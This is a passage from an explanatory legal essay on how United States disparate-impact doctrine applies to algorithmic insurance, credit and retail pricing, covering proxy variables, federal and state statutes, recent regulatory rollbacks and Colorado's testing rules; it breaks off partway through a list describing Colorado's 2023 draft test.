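# Disparate impact as a legal test for algorithmic pricing, and the dispute over proxy variables

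## What the disparate-impact test asks of a price

Disparate impact is a doctrine of United States discrimination law under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects, even if nobody intended harm. The doctrine applies when the practice disproportionately burdens a protected class (a group defined by a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race or sex) and the business cannot justify it. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of the protected trait, and it generally requires proof of intent. A lender commits disparate treatment if it quotes Black applicants a higher rate because they are Black. If it instead adds a surcharge to small loans, and its Black customers tend to take out smaller loans, it may still have to justify the surcharge even though it did not treat customers differently because of race.

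Courts developed the disparate-impact test for hiring and promotion. Companies now use statistical models to set many prices for insurance, credit and retail goods, and regulators, insurers and civil-rights groups disagree about how the test applies to these prices. There is little case law on the test in insurance. The actuary Chibanda reported in *Defining Discrimination in Insurance* (2022) that no one had yet won a disparate-impact suit against an insurer.

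### Griggs v. Duke Power

The doctrine goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which concerned a power station in Draper, North Carolina. The plant had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four departments. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal ban on employment discrimination, took effect on July 2, 1965. Duke Power dropped its openly racial policy that year but kept a 1955 rule that required a high school diploma for the better departments, and extended it to transfers out of Labor. On the day Title VII took effect, the company also added two aptitude tests for new employees. The passing scores were near the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half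 of all graduates.

Neither requirement mentioned race, and the lower courts found no racial purpose behind them, but their effects differed widely by race. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. As evidence on the tests, the Court cited an earlier case before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. In that case, 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers passed a battery that included the same two tests.

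The Court ruled against the company. It held that good intentions do not save a requirement that works as a "built-in headwind" for minority workers and is unrelated to the job, and that the employer must show the relation. Duke Power had no such evidence. It had adopted both requirements without studying whether they predicted performance, and a vice president testified that the company believed they would generally improve the workforce. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do the work well and win promotions.

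In the same opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court traced the gap in test results to segregated schools, so a neutral rule could be unlawful because it carried forward a disadvantage that the employer had not created. But the Court did not require equal results. Congress had not ordered employers to prefer less qualified applicants, and employers could keep a test if it measured "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract." Much of the argument over pricing is about what the equivalent of "the job" is when the decision is a premium or an interest rate.

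### The three steps and who must prove what

Later law arranged these ideas into three steps. Take an insurer that charges more to drivers with poor credit histories.

1. The plaintiff must prove that a practice causes disproportionate harm to a protected class. A difference between two groups' average premiums does not suffice alone. The plaintiff has to tie it to something the insurer does, here the use of credit history.
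2. The burden then moves to the insurer, which must justify the practice by a legitimate need, for instance by showing that credit history predicts claims.
3. If the insurer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists: another practice, perhaps one built on recorded mileage, that would serve the same need with less harm.

The defendant's burden at the justification step has changed over time. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer had only a burden of production, which required some evidence of a business reason, while the plaintiff kept the burden of persuading the court. Congress reversed this rule for employment cases in 1991. Title VII, as reproduced in the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, now requires the employer to "demonstrate" that the practice is "job related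 for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." For the concept of an alternative practice, the statute uses the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided.

The Fair Housing Act rule, *Discriminatory effect prohibited* in the eCFR, also puts the burden of justification on the defendant, who must show that the practice is necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory" interest. The rule covers harm that a practice "predictably" will cause as well as harm that has already happened, and it bars hypothetical or speculative justifications. At the last step, a housing plaintiff need only prove that an alternative would serve the defendant's interests with a less discriminatory effect, while a Title VII plaintiff must also show that the employer refused to adopt it. This difference can decide a pricing case, since an insurer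 may never have had the chance to refuse a model that an expert witness built for the trial.

The housing rule was still in force in July 2026, but the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had proposed in January to delete it and leave the test to the courts (HUD 2026). The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but it declined to consider which standards and burdens should apply, as HUD (2023) noted when it reinstated the rule. The test applies only where a statute or regulation creates it. Under the Constitution, a government policy counts as racial discrimination only if it has a discriminatory purpose.

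### How a company builds an automated price

An insurer does not know what a policy will cost until the year is over, so it has to predict its losses when it sets the price, as the Oklahoma Insurance Department's *Pricing Insurance* explains. It makes the prediction with a model that it fits to past policies and claims. The facts about a customer or place that the model uses to set the price are called rating variables.

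Actuaries commonly use generalized linear models, a family of regression methods, for this. *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating* (Goldburd, Khare and colleagues, 2021) is a full guide to them. One of them, Poisson regression, predicts how many claims a policyholder will make. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Risk Classification* shows how to combine it with a multiplicative tariff, in which the company starts from a base premium and multiplies it by one number for each rating variable. The fitting procedure finds the multipliers that best match past claims, so each one reflects the effect of its variable with the other recorded variables held fixed.

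A hypothetical car tariff by Kelvin and colleagues starts with a base premium of $850. This is multiplied by 1.000 for men or 0.975 for women, and by 1.250 for drivers under 25 or 1.125 for drivers aged 31 to 35. A man of 22 therefore pays $1,062.50, a woman of 22 pays $1,035.94 and a man of 33 pays $956.25. The tariff uses sex directly, so the 0.975 multiplier would count as disparate treatment under a law that forbade pricing by sex, without measuring average premiums.

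A premium must cover the insurer's expenses as well as the expected cost of claims, and some of those expenses grow with the premium. If claims should cost $680 and the agent's commission is 15% of the premium, the insurer has to charge $800 to cover those two costs, before other expenses and profit. Actuaries call a price built up from costs the technical price. In some markets, according to Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Premium Foundations*, it is only an input to the price that the customer sees. The FCA, the United Kingdom's financial regulator, counts the technical, risk-based price as one of two main components of car and home insurance prices.

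After estimating costs, an insurer adjusts the price for competition and demand. It may use a second model to estimate how likely each customer is to leave if the price goes up, and can then charge a larger markup to those who would probably stay. Lenders set prices in a similar way, using expected default instead of expected claims. In retail, an item costs the seller about the same whoever buys it, so a personalized price mostly reflects demand.

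A disparity can enter at any of these layers, and one can exist even when groups pay the same price. *When algorithms set your premium* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a group that is lower risk but less inclined to shop around. An insurer can charge that group the same premium as everyone else and earn a higher markup, because the group's expected claims are lower.

### Why leaving out race does not remove its influence

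Chibanda notes that insurers in the United States generally do not collect their customers' race, religion or national origin. The result is an unaware price, meaning a price from a model that never received the protected trait. An unaware price can still differ between groups for more than one reason.

The simplest explanation is that the groups differ in an ordinary rating variable, such as age. Suppose, under the tariff above, that 30% of the men in one group are below 25 and the rest are 33, while in another group only 10% are below 25. The first group's average premium is then $988.13 and the second's is $966.88, although any two men of the same age pay the same. Age is not a proxy for group membership here, because young drivers cost more to insure within both groups.

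Reconstruction is a different mechanism, and it depends on clues that are individually weak. Suppose one customer in five belongs to a minority group. Members are four times as likely as other people to live in a certain neighborhood, so a customer with that address is as likely as not to be a member. A short credit history, twice as common in the group, raises the chance to two in three. A pattern of purchases that is one and a half times as common in the group raises it to three in four. (This assumes that the clues are independent within each group. Real clues overlap, and each usually adds less.)

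Suppose members of the group cost the insurer an average of $1,000 a year and everyone else $800, for some reason missing from the data, and the three clues are related to cost only through group membership. A customer with all three clues has a 75% chance of being in the group, so the best prediction of their cost is three quarters of $1,000 plus one quarter of $800, or $950. For a customer about whom the insurer knows nothing, it is $840. The extra $110 comes entirely from the higher probability of membership. No one designed the model to estimate race, and its output contains no estimate of race. The model was fitted to predict cost, and the clues help only because they predict membership. If the company deletes the address, a refitted model will put more weight on the credit and shopping data.

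This is why *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) treats removing sensitive attributes as insufficient, because machine learning models can in effect rebuild them from neutral features. Huang reports that the law professor Daniel Schwarcz went further at a June 2026 workshop, arguing that such models will inevitably proxy for protected status whenever that status helps to predict losses, and that banning suspect traits is no longer enough. The condition about predicting losses matters because, if the two groups in the example had cost the same, the clues would have carried no information about cost and the model would not have used them.

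Address is informative partly because of earlier discrimination. In the 1930s the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, had its underwriters consider whether a neighborhood was safe from "inharmonious racial groups," and its manual linked stable property values to continued occupancy by the same social and racial classes. Chibanda points out that the same system could also do harm without any intent to discriminate. An underwriter who thought small lots undesirable would have turned away more minority borrowers, because they tended to own small lots.

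Sometimes a disparity comes from the quantity a model uses as a proxy for what it is meant to measure. Chibanda describes an algorithm from the health company Optum that gave patients a risk score and automatically enrolled those above the 97th percentile in a program of extra care. The algorithm relied on past health spending and did not use race. Because Black patients typically spend less on health care than white patients, it scored them as healthier than they were.

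### Forbid, correct or allow

Duke Power lost because it could not connect its tests to the work. A company with a pricing model is in a much stronger position, because its variables are in the model for their power to predict. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst warned that models trained on past data can reproduce past discrimination, and that an employer might then defend the model by pointing to its accuracy. The same problem arises in pricing whenever a variable both predicts cost and tracks a protected trait.

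Credit history is the usual example. Philip Barlow of the District of Columbia's insurance department told the June 2026 workshop that his office had wanted to ban credit scores, but became more conflicted after it obtained insurers' claims data and found that the claims corresponded to the premiums. He added that insurers can explain the statistical reason for what their models do, but not always the rational reason.

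Those who would allow such variables argue that a premium is fair if it matches expected claims, whichever groups end up paying more. NAMIC's *Risk Based Pricing*, from a trade association of mutual insurers, calls risk-based pricing the core principle of the business. On this view, the customer with three clues in the example above should pay $950. But that customer may not belong to the group, and would then be paying $110 extra for resembling people who do.

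Others would forbid the variable. According to Chibanda, California, Hawaii and Massachusetts prohibit credit-based scores in car insurance. A coalition of 27 organizations asked the Federal Trade Commission in September 2026 to ban personalized pricing outright, as Smith (2026) reports in *National Fair Housing Alliance and The Leadership Conference Lead Coalition of 27*. A ban on one variable is easy to check, but it also discards any information about cost that the variable provided for reasons unrelated to race, and the remaining variables can still serve as proxies in its place.

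Correction is meant to avoid both problems by keeping the variable but removing the part of its influence that comes from the protected trait. In the example, the corrected price would be $840 for everyone. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) states the underlying criterion that rating variables should not serve as statistical substitutes for a protected trait, though people disagree about how to define this formally.

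To make the correction, someone has to know or estimate each customer's race while building the model, which raises the main legal objection to the test. In an August 2026 notice about a different set of its rules, HUD (2026) argued that liability for effects pushes organizations to consider race and to balance outcomes by race, which the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids. Title VII itself prohibits employers from adjusting test scores by race. The objection has less force against dropping a practice than against adjusting one. Duke Power could have complied with *Griggs* by dropping two requirements it had never checked, without considering any applicant's race. Complying is harder for an insurer whose variable does predict claims.

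## Finding a United States law that reaches the price

The Black workers at Duke Power could challenge the company's tests because Title VII covers employment. No federal statute covers prices in general. Congress passed separate laws for housing, credit and contracts, which differ in the traits they protect and in whether a discriminatory effect alone is enough to break them. Someone who wants to challenge a price therefore has to start by finding out which law, if any, covers the product.

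Suppose a Black couple with a short credit history buy a house and a car. Their credit history raises their mortgage rate, home insurance premium, car loan rate and car insurance premium. The four companies may use closely related scores, and the average gap between Black and white customers might be the same at each. The couple's legal position would still depend on which price they challenged.

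### Housing: the Fair Housing Act

The Fair Housing Act is the natural starting point for any price connected with a home, because the Supreme Court has held that it allows disparate impact claims. The Act dates from 1968 and prohibits discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin in the sale, rental or financing of dwellings. Its ban on discriminatory rental terms covers the rent itself, including rent that a landlord sets with software.

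The Act also applies to loans for buying, improving or maintaining a home, and to home equity lines and second mortgages that use the home as collateral, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), an analysis from a consumer-law advocacy group. A successful plaintiff can recover damages, including punitive damages, and attorney fees.

Home insurance is a less obvious case because the Act's ban on housing discrimination does not mention it. Some courts have applied the ban to insurers, reasoning that banks will not lend on an uninsured house and most buyers need a loan, so an insurer that refuses coverage can make a house unavailable. The federal appeals court in Chicago accepted this argument in *NAACP v. American Family Mutual Insurance Co.* (1992), a case about insurance in Black neighborhoods of Milwaukee. Another appeals court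 had rejected it in *Mackey v. Nationwide* (1984). HUD's regulations separately forbid insurers to offer property or hazard insurance for dwellings on different terms because of race.

### Credit: the Equal Credit Opportunity Act

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) applies to every aspect of a credit transaction, including the interest rate. Congress passed it to stop lenders from discriminating against women and later added other traits. It now bars discrimination based on race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, or income from public assistance, and it protects both businesses and consumers who borrow.

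Our couple could use ECOA against both of their lenders. The Fair Housing Act also covers their mortgage. For car loans, credit cards and unsecured personal loans, ECOA is the only federal statute under which a borrower might win by proving discriminatory effects alone, and the government now denies that it allows such claims.

ECOA does not cover the couple's car insurance premium, because the premium buys a promise to pay claims and is not a loan. Even if the lender and the insurer used the same credit report for the same car, the statute would cover only the financing.

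### Why car insurance often falls outside

The remaining federal law is Section 1981, which began as part of the Civil Rights Act of 1866. It gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens." Insurance policies and retail purchases are contracts, so the law reaches nearly every price a company charges. But the Supreme Court held in *General Building Contractors Association v. Pennsylvania* (1982) that it requires intent. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Court added that the plaintiff must prove that the loss would not have happened but for race. Section 1981 does not cover sex discrimination.

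A company can know about a disparity without intending it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court defined discriminatory purpose as choosing a course of action "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" that harm. Under that definition, an insurer does not discriminate intentionally if it learns that its credit variable raises Black customers' premiums but keeps the variable because it predicts claims.

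Title VI of the Civil Rights Act does not solve the problem. It applies to programs that receive federal money, and since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) private plaintiffs can use it only against intentional discrimination. As a result, usually no federal disparate-impact law covers car insurance premiums or the prices of ordinary retail goods, however large the price gap between groups.

| Price | Main federal law | Are effects alone enough? |
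|---|---|---|
| Rent | Fair Housing Act | Yes |
| Mortgage | Fair Housing Act, ECOA | Yes under the Fair Housing Act; disputed under ECOA |
| Home insurance | Fair Housing Act | Yes, unless state insurance law displaces the claim |
| Car loan, credit card, personal loan | ECOA | Disputed |
| Car insurance | Section 1981 | No |
| Retail goods | Section 1981 | No |

### When state insurance law displaces a federal claim

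Insurers have a defense that lenders and landlords lack. In 1944 the Supreme Court held that insurance was interstate commerce and therefore subject to federal law, which alarmed the states that had always regulated it. Congress responded with the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which bars courts from reading a federal statute to "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law that regulates the business of insurance, unless the federal statute "specifically relates" to insurance. The Fair Housing Act and Section 1981 are both general statutes, so the dispute is usually about whether applying them would "impair" state insurance law.

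The Supreme Court set the modern test in *Humana v. Forsyth* (1999). A federal law can operate alongside state insurance regulation if it does not directly conflict with that regulation, frustrate a declared state policy or interfere with how the state administers its rules. Courts applying this test reached different results in two cases about credit scores.

In *Dehoyos v. Allstate* (2003), Black and Hispanic customers alleged that Allstate had intentionally discriminated by using credit scoring to charge minority customers more for car and home insurance. They sued under Section 1981, Section 1982 (its companion law on property) and the Fair Housing Act. Allstate asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that insurance pricing was a matter for the states. A divided federal appeals court refused because Allstate had not identified a state law or policy that the suit would impair. The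 fact that Texas and Florida regulated insurance was not enough. The court did not decide whether the scores were discriminatory, and the parties later settled.

In *Ojo v. Farmers*, Patrick Ojo, a Black homeowner in Texas, sued his insurer after his premium went up even though he had made no claims. Farmers attributed the increase to his credit information. Ojo alleged that the company's credit scoring had a disparate impact on minority customers and so violated the Fair Housing Act. He did not allege intentional discrimination. The federal appeals court needed to know what Texas law allowed before it could decide whether the claim would impair that law, so it asked the Texas Supreme Court.

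A 2003 Texas statute let insurers use credit scores as long as the factors in them did not amount to unfair discrimination. In 2011 the Texas Supreme Court held that the statute did not prohibit race-neutral factors, even if they had a racially disparate impact. A federal court that ruled against the scores because of their effects would have forbidden something Texas permitted. Ojo's claim therefore failed under McCarran-Ferguson, and no court decided whether Farmers could justify its scores.

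The two decisions can be reconciled. Texas prohibits insurers from charging more because of race, so a federal claim of intentional discrimination, as in *Dehoyos*, does not conflict with state law, while a claim based on effects, as in *Ojo*, does. *Ojo* is also a ruling about Texas law, so it does not settle the question for states whose legislatures have said nothing about credit scores or have banned them.

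A claim can fail even when the law does not expressly permit the variable in question. In *Saunders v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* (2008), another federal appeals court rejected a disparate-impact challenge to home insurance rates in Missouri because deciding it would have interfered with the state's supervision of rates. This reasoning is potentially much broader than that in *Ojo*, since most states supervise home insurance rates in some way. Depending on the state, the couple in the example could therefore see a Fair Housing Act claim against the mortgage lender go ahead while an identical claim against the home insurer failed.

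### The federal government's retreat

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." It directed agencies to review regulations that impose this liability and consider amending or repealing them. The order's main argument is that the doctrine protects equal outcomes at the expense of equal opportunity, because any difference in results creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination."

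The order's account of a nearly insurmountable presumption is a poor description of the three-step test as courts apply it to prices. If it were accurate, insurers would be losing these cases, but Chibanda found no plaintiff who had won one. The order is more persuasive if the concern is the cost of compliance, since a company may drop a useful variable or settle a weak claim to avoid a long statistical dispute.

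The largest change so far concerns credit. The CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, writes Regulation B, which implements ECOA. Since 1977 the regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs* to apply to creditworthiness decisions. The official commentary restated the test for lenders.

The CFPB proposed to remove this language in November 2025 and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It adopted the rule as proposed. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the congressional auditor's report on the rule, lists April 22, 2026 as the rule's publication date and July 21 as its effective date. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for the effects test.

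Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion can still violate ECOA if it works as a proxy for a protected trait, but only when someone "designed or applied" it intending to help or harm people because of that trait. A lender would break this rule by picking neighborhoods because Black families lived there, but not by using a model that reconstructed race from an address, a short credit history and a pattern of purchases, provided that nobody intended the result. The commentary therefore resolves the dispute over unintended proxies in the lender's favor, at least for the regulator's own purposes.

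### Does ECOA allow claims based on effects?

The CFPB bases its case on the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the listed traits. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) summarizes the agency's view that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action. Other statutes do refer to effects. Title VII, for example, prohibits employers from classifying employees in ways that would "adversely affect" their status because of race. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the CFPB found no such language in ECOA. The agency also objected that the original regulation had relied solely on legislative history, specifically the committee reports that accompanied the 1976 amendments.

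Opponents answer that those reports are unusually clear. NCLC points out that both the Senate and House committees recorded that the *Griggs* approach should apply to credit. Congress later amended ECOA several times without changing the regulation. In 1994 the Justice Department and the main banking and housing regulators jointly accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act. The Illinois Attorney General, who objected to the proposal with counterparts from other states, also relied on Congress's intent in 1976.

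NCLC also argues from the text that *Griggs* interpreted the same language as ECOA's. This argument is weaker, because the part of Title VII at issue in *Griggs* included the words "adversely affect", which ECOA lacks. A better textual reply comes from the Fair Housing Act. Its section on mortgages forbids discrimination in the terms of a loan "because of" race and the other traits without mentioning effects, yet the Supreme Court read that section in 2015 to allow disparate-impact claims.

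The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB is right that ECOA has no explicit effects language, but the mortgage section shows that a statute can support such claims without it. A court that gives weight to history would probably side with the opponents, while one that looks mainly at the text could go either way.

*National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB*, filed in the federal district court in Washington in 2026, may produce an answer. The plaintiff asks the court to set the rule aside, arguing that it conflicts with ECOA, that the agency's cost-benefit analysis and response to comments were inadequate, and that the CFPB's acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The court could strike down the rule on some of these grounds without deciding what ECOA means. The plaintiff did not ask for a temporary halt, so the suit did not stop the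 rule from taking effect in July.

### HUD's three rules and the proposal to remove them

HUD has changed its position on the Fair Housing Act more often than the CFPB has on ECOA. HUD's 2013 rule formally recognized disparate-impact claims and set out the burdens of proof. Two insurance trade groups quickly challenged the 2013 rule in court, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026).

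In September 2020, the first Trump administration replaced HUD's 2013 rule with one much more favorable to companies with predictive models. A defendant could defeat a claim by showing that its policy was meant to predict some outcome, that the prediction served a valid interest, and that the outcome did not fall more heavily on the protected class than on similar people outside it. HUD also added language on state insurance laws. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the rule in October 2020, before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 version in 2023.

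The January 2026 proposal would delete the rule without replacing it. HUD said the regulation no longer reflected current case law. In August, HUD issued a supplementary proposal to remove disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI rules, which apply to organizations that receive HUD funding. The Justice Department had already done the same with its own Title VI regulations in December 2025. HUD's August notice also reopened the comment period for 60 days, so the January proposal was still not final. No final rule appears to have followed by early December 2026.

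### Deleting a regulation does not amend the statute

Neither agency can change what Congress enacted. HUD indirectly acknowledged this when it defended a comment period of 30 days instead of the usual 60, writing that removing the rule "does not change any requirements or affect any rights or obligations." If HUD removes the rule, a borrower could still bring a disparate-impact claim over a mortgage, because that right comes from the Fair Housing Act as the Supreme Court has interpreted it.

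The CFPB has gone further than HUD, which proposes to say nothing about disparate impact and leave the matter to the courts. Regulation B now states that disparate-impact claims do not exist under the statute it implements. Courts once deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and the new Regulation B might then have ended the argument. But in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. This weakens the CFPB's new reading, but it would have weakened the old one equally, so a plaintiff can no longer win by pointing to fifty years of Regulation B and asking the court to defer.

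The changes still matter in practice. A person who overpays for a car loan sees only their own price and cannot compare it with other people's. Regulators can examine a lender's whole portfolio without filing a lawsuit, while private plaintiffs need enough evidence to start a case before they can demand the company's data. If regulators stop looking for disparate impact, many price gaps will never be discovered.

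ECOA also protects lenders for acts done in good faith in conformity with an official CFPB rule, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A lender could invoke this protection for prices it set while the 2026 rule was in force, though it is uncertain whether it would succeed, since the rule does not tell lenders to use any particular variable. But ECOA allows suits for up to five years after a violation, so a future administration could challenge prices that lenders are charging now.

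These changes have less effect on mortgages, because the Fair Housing Act also covers them. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the biggest consequences will probably be where that Act does not apply: credit cards, personal loans, car finance and some small-business lending. The couple's car loan is now much harder to challenge under federal law, while their mortgage is about as hard to challenge as before.

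### What the states keep

State civil-rights laws do not depend on federal regulations, and some cover transactions and traits that the federal statutes leave out. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute, and those in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York are strong. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful under state law. In May 2026, Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law.

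A statute that covers a price may still not allow claims based on effects. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to businesses of every kind, so it appears to cover retail prices and car insurance premiums, but the California Supreme Court held in *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991) that it generally requires intentional discrimination. A claimant therefore has to check in each state whether the law covers the price and whether it requires proof of intent.

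New Jersey has the most detailed rules. The Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), which interpret the state's Law Against Discrimination, took effect on December 15, 2025. State officials say the rules create no new liability and only clarify how the agency and courts analyze disparate impact claims, according to Insider NJ's *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules* (2025).

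Several of the provisions apply directly to automated prices. The housing rules cover the price of a real estate transaction and the terms of housing finance, as well as refusals. A company that uses an outside vendor's system must take reasonable steps to ensure that the system complies, so a lender cannot simply blame the firm that sold it a score. A claimant can challenge a policy once the company has approved or announced it, even if the company has not started using it, but not while staff are still debating it. Each side needs empirical evidence, which anecdotes can only supplement.

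New Jersey's rule differs most from federal law in who must prove whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Under HUD's rule, the plaintiff must prove that there is one, but in New Jersey housing and housing-finance cases, the company must prove that there is none. It can do so by identifying the options it considered and explaining why it chose the one it did. A mortgage lender that tested twenty versions of its pricing model and kept the results is therefore in a better position than one that built only one version. In employment, public accommodations and contracting cases, the claimant still has the burden of proof.

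The rules give a concrete example involving credit history, though it concerns access to housing and not its price. A landlord who automatically rejects every applicant without a credit score, or with a score below some minimum, may be unable to justify the policy. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights regards an individual assessment as a likely less discriminatory alternative. This assessment would consider whether the items in the credit report are relevant to paying rent, along with evidence such as twelve months of on-time rent payments. It is hard to see how this would apply to an insurer that prices hundreds of thousands of policies by formula.

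The rules may not apply to that insurer anyway. Their list of covered entities includes lending institutions, housing providers and places of public accommodation, but does not name insurers. It also includes anyone who must comply with the main section of the Law Against Discrimination, so insurers could arguably be covered that way.

Other states have responded to the federal retreat by restating their existing law. In September 2026 the Massachusetts Attorney General issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* with the attorneys general of thirteen other states: Maryland, New York, California, Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, New Mexico, Oregon, Vermont and Washington. New Jersey did not sign it. The attorneys general describe disparate-impact liability as longstanding and constitutional, and say that neither the President nor federal agencies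 can rewrite laws passed by Congress. The guidance creates no new rights or obligations and has no section on pricing. Its practical value is in signaling that these offices intend to keep bringing cases.

Massachusetts has brought such a case in lending. Paul Hastings' *Disparate Impact Lives* describes a settlement that requires a lender to run fair-lending tests on all its AI underwriting models and set up an internal team to oversee them. These terms are stricter than anything Regulation B now requires of the lender.

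The federal government may try to limit state disparate-impact laws. Executive Order 14281 also told the U.S. Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides these laws or whether they have constitutional defects. An executive order cannot by itself invalidate a state statute, so the government would have to persuade a court to do so.

McCarran-Ferguson does not block claims under state law, because it restrains only federal statutes. But insurers have other defenses in state court, including the filed-rate doctrine. Courts in many states apply this doctrine and refuse to second-guess a rate that an insurer has filed with its regulator. A driver who objects to the use of credit history may therefore have a better chance with the insurance commissioner than with a judge. Colorado and New York have written rules for insurers that directly address proxies.

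## Tests written by insurance regulators

State laws generally require that insurance rates not be excessive, inadequate or "unfairly discriminatory." The ban on unfair discrimination is the main fairness rule that insurance commissioners apply to car premiums. It is older than *Griggs* and does not depend on protected classes. Under this rule, a rate is unfairly discriminatory if customers with the same expected claims and expenses pay different prices, or if the price differences do not match the differences in expected cost. An insurer that charges 22-year-old men more than 33-year-old men can satisfy the rule with data showing that the younger men cost more to insure. Many states separately forbid insurers to use race as a rating variable.

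### Why accurate prices can pass one test and fail another

The customer in the earlier example has three clues to minority-group membership and a predicted cost of $950. Customers with those clues cost $950 on average, so a commissioner who applies only the cost standard has no reason to object to a $950 premium, even though the clues predict cost only through group membership. The commissioner would usually also accept a flat $840 premium for everyone, since insurers don't have to use every variable that predicts claims.

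Under the disparate-impact test, accuracy is a defense, but a less discriminatory alternative can defeat it. The cost standard does not require a comparison with alternatives, so an insurer with two equally accurate models may choose the one with the larger racial gap.

The cost standard is sometimes the stricter of the two. An insurer's markup on customers who are unlikely to shop around is unrelated to expected cost, so it may be unfairly discriminatory even if it falls equally on every racial group.

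States still base new rules on the older standard of actuarial justification. *Missouri targets not-at-fault surcharges in auto rate overhaul* (Romero, 2026) reports that Missouri proposed in November 2026 to require such justification for all car insurance rates by 2028. The proposal would also ban surcharges on drivers who were not at fault in an accident.

### Colorado's definition, element by element

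Colorado kept the phrase "unfair discrimination" and gave it an additional meaning. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169*, which became law in July 2021, prohibits unfair discrimination in any insurance practice based on race, color, religion, disability, ethnic or national origin, sex, sexual orientation, or gender identity or expression. The act also prohibits insurers from using external consumer data, or models built on such data, in a way that unfairly discriminates on those grounds. The insurance commissioner implements this second ban by adopting rules for each type of insurance. Consumer Reports' *Memorandum of Support for SB 21-169* (2021) backed the bill because of longstanding concerns about prices that varied with credit history, education and occupation.

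Under the statute, unfair discrimination includes any use of external data or a model that meets three conditions.

The data or model must correlate with a protected trait. The statute sets no minimum strength for the correlation, so almost any fact about where people live or how they spend money will meet this condition. External data means information that supplements traditional underwriting, and the statute's list includes credit scores, locations and purchasing habits, which cover all three clues in the example.

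The use must also result in a disproportionately negative outcome for the protected class. This corresponds to the first step of the disparate-impact test and, as in *Griggs*, does not require intent. The statute does not specify how large the difference must be or which other factors to hold constant when measuring it.

Finally, the negative outcome must exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs for underwriting." This condition is the justification step, but it is hard to apply as written because a price gap, which is an amount of money, cannot literally exceed a correlation, which is a number between minus one and one.

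The condition could mean that the price gap between groups must not exceed the cost gap. In the example, members of the minority group cost the insurer $200 more on average. The clues identify members imperfectly, so the average price gap would be less than $200 and the insurer would comply. Alternatively, the condition could apply to each variable separately and count only that variable's own relationship to losses. The three clues predict losses only because they indicate group membership, so any surcharge based on them would be excessive.

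The two interpretations therefore give opposite answers about a pure proxy. Comparing groups fits the text better, because the definition refers to an outcome for a protected class and then to losses. But under that interpretation, the law would add little to the cost standard for an insurer that prices accurately. The statute also has no step for considering less discriminatory alternatives.

The law does not require insurers to test traditional underwriting practices, unless they combine them with external data in a model that must be tested. An older Colorado provision still lets insurers classify by sex when actuarial statistics justify it. Most commercial insurance is exempt, but the law applies to small-business policies with annual premiums of $10,000 or less. Insurers do not have to collect data on race, so tests have to rely on estimates of it.

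### The 2023 draft test for life insurance

In late September 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator proposed a way to turn the definition into a calculation. Comments were open until October 26, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* applied only to life insurers that used external data in underwriting. They would have repeated the following test every year:

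1. Estimate the race or ethnicity of every applicant since the insurer began using external data. The draft required BIFSG, which makes the estimate from first name, surname and address, and used four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and white.
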